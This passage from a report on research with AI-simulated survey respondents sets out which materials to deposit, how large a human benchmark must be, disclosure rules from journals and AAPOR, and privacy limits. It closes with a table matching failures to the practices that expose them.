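8. Human answers to the same question, with the questionnaire and the dates. A stranger could check whether people react to the cost in the same way.

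The first seven files would usually be only a few megabytes. The researchers could have edited the replies, but an outsider could rerun 100 randomly chosen prompts and would probably notice any large changes. This check becomes impossible once the company withdraws the model, so it is best done before publication.

The eighth file costs the most. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the researchers would need about 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3. At $5 each, that is about $4,000, compared with $10 for the simulation. If the model has doubled the size of the effect, as GPT-4 roughly did in Hewitt and colleagues' archive, they would need about 3,100 people. Researchers who can't afford this can still publish the first seven files, but they should describe the result as a finding about the model.

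### What journals and professional bodies ask for

About half of the journals in SCORE's sample require authors to share data. Such a rule would normally cover the simulated answers in this deposit, but not necessarily earlier runs, which don't appear in the paper. GUIDE-LLM is voluntary unless a journal adopts it, and preregistration for simulations is still mostly a proposal. Vaccaro wants journals and conferences to encourage or require preregistration, while Thomas and colleagues suggest encouraging it.

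Survey researchers have a clearer rule about labels. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) revised its *Code of Ethics* in June 2026. Under the revised code, AI-generated responses don't count as "participants", and anyone who includes them in a study of public opinion must identify them as AI-generated. The code also reserves words such as "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people. A month earlier, an AAPOR task force published a report on the use of AI throughout the survey process (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research*, 2026) and developed a tool for disclosing that use.

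A company that followed AAPOR's rule couldn't present simulated answers as a poll, which would prevent the most misleading use of them. But readers couldn't tell from the simulation label how accurate the answers are. The company could still have tried 50 configurations and reported only the best one.

In *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM*, Sarstedt, Adler and colleagues (2026) give marketing researchers more demanding, though non-binding, advice. They recommend using several models, examining how results vary between prompts, and comparing both individual answers and the whole sample with human data. They had reviewed 285 comparisons between silicon samples and people, and found similar results in 24.9%, partly similar results in 9.8% and different results in 65.3%. Given that record, it seems reasonable for a client to demand a human benchmark before paying for synthetic respondents.

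### Limits set by privacy and closed models

Researchers can't always publish their full prompts. The prompt for a digital twin may contain a two-hour interview with a real person, or hundreds of their answers about health, income and politics. Removing the name may not hide who the person is, because few people share the same combination of answers. The researchers could publish the template with an invented person's details and let approved checkers see the real prompts under a confidentiality agreement. Fewer people could then check the study, but this is better than asking everyone to trust a summary.

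Privacy also affects which models researchers can use. Sending participants' answers to a commercial service gives the company data it may keep. The GUIDE-LLM form includes a question about whether participants agreed to this, and mentions the MIMIC hospital datasets, which researchers may use with OpenAI's models only if the company retains none of the data. According to *Code in Action*, from the market-research body Insights Association, consent forms should clearly cover later uses such as modelling and simulation. Researchers who ran older surveys often won't have sought this consent, because nobody expected the answers to be used to build digital twins.

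Researchers who use a closed model don't have some of the information an outside checker would want, such as whether the company has changed the model's hidden instructions. With an open-weight model, they can keep sensitive data on their own computers, but the model's training data may be just as secret.

### Which practice exposes which failure

| Failure | Practice that exposes it | Material needed | Remaining gap |
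|---|---|---|---|
| The authors tried many configurations and reported the best | Specification curve, or registration for a future model | Results of every configuration, or a dated plan with a rule for choosing the model | Authors can hide runs, and models may share a bias |
| The model had seen the published result | Test on human results newer than the training cutoff | Dated model name, training cutoff and publication dates | Similar older studies may still have been in the training data |
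| People would answer differently | Comparison with a human benchmark | Human answers to the same question, and a standard for success set in advance | The match may not hold for other questions, groups or years |
| A huge simulated sample makes a biased result look precise | Statistical calibration | Human and simulated answers for the same people | The human sample may be unrepresentative or include AI answers |
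| The authors dropped refusals or odd replies | Repeating the data cleaning | Every raw reply, and the cleaning code | Authors can delete replies before depositing them |
| The model has changed or disappeared | Analysis of saved answers, and a second run on an open-weight model | Raw answers, downloaded weights and software settings | Nobody can put new questions to the withdrawn model |
| A simulated society depends on an unreported rule | Independent rebuilding from the written description | A full description in a format such as ODD+LLM, and the original code | Nobody can read the rules inside the language model |
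| A company presents simulated answers as a poll | Compulsory labelling | A statement of which answers came from people | A correct label doesn't show whether the answers are accurate |
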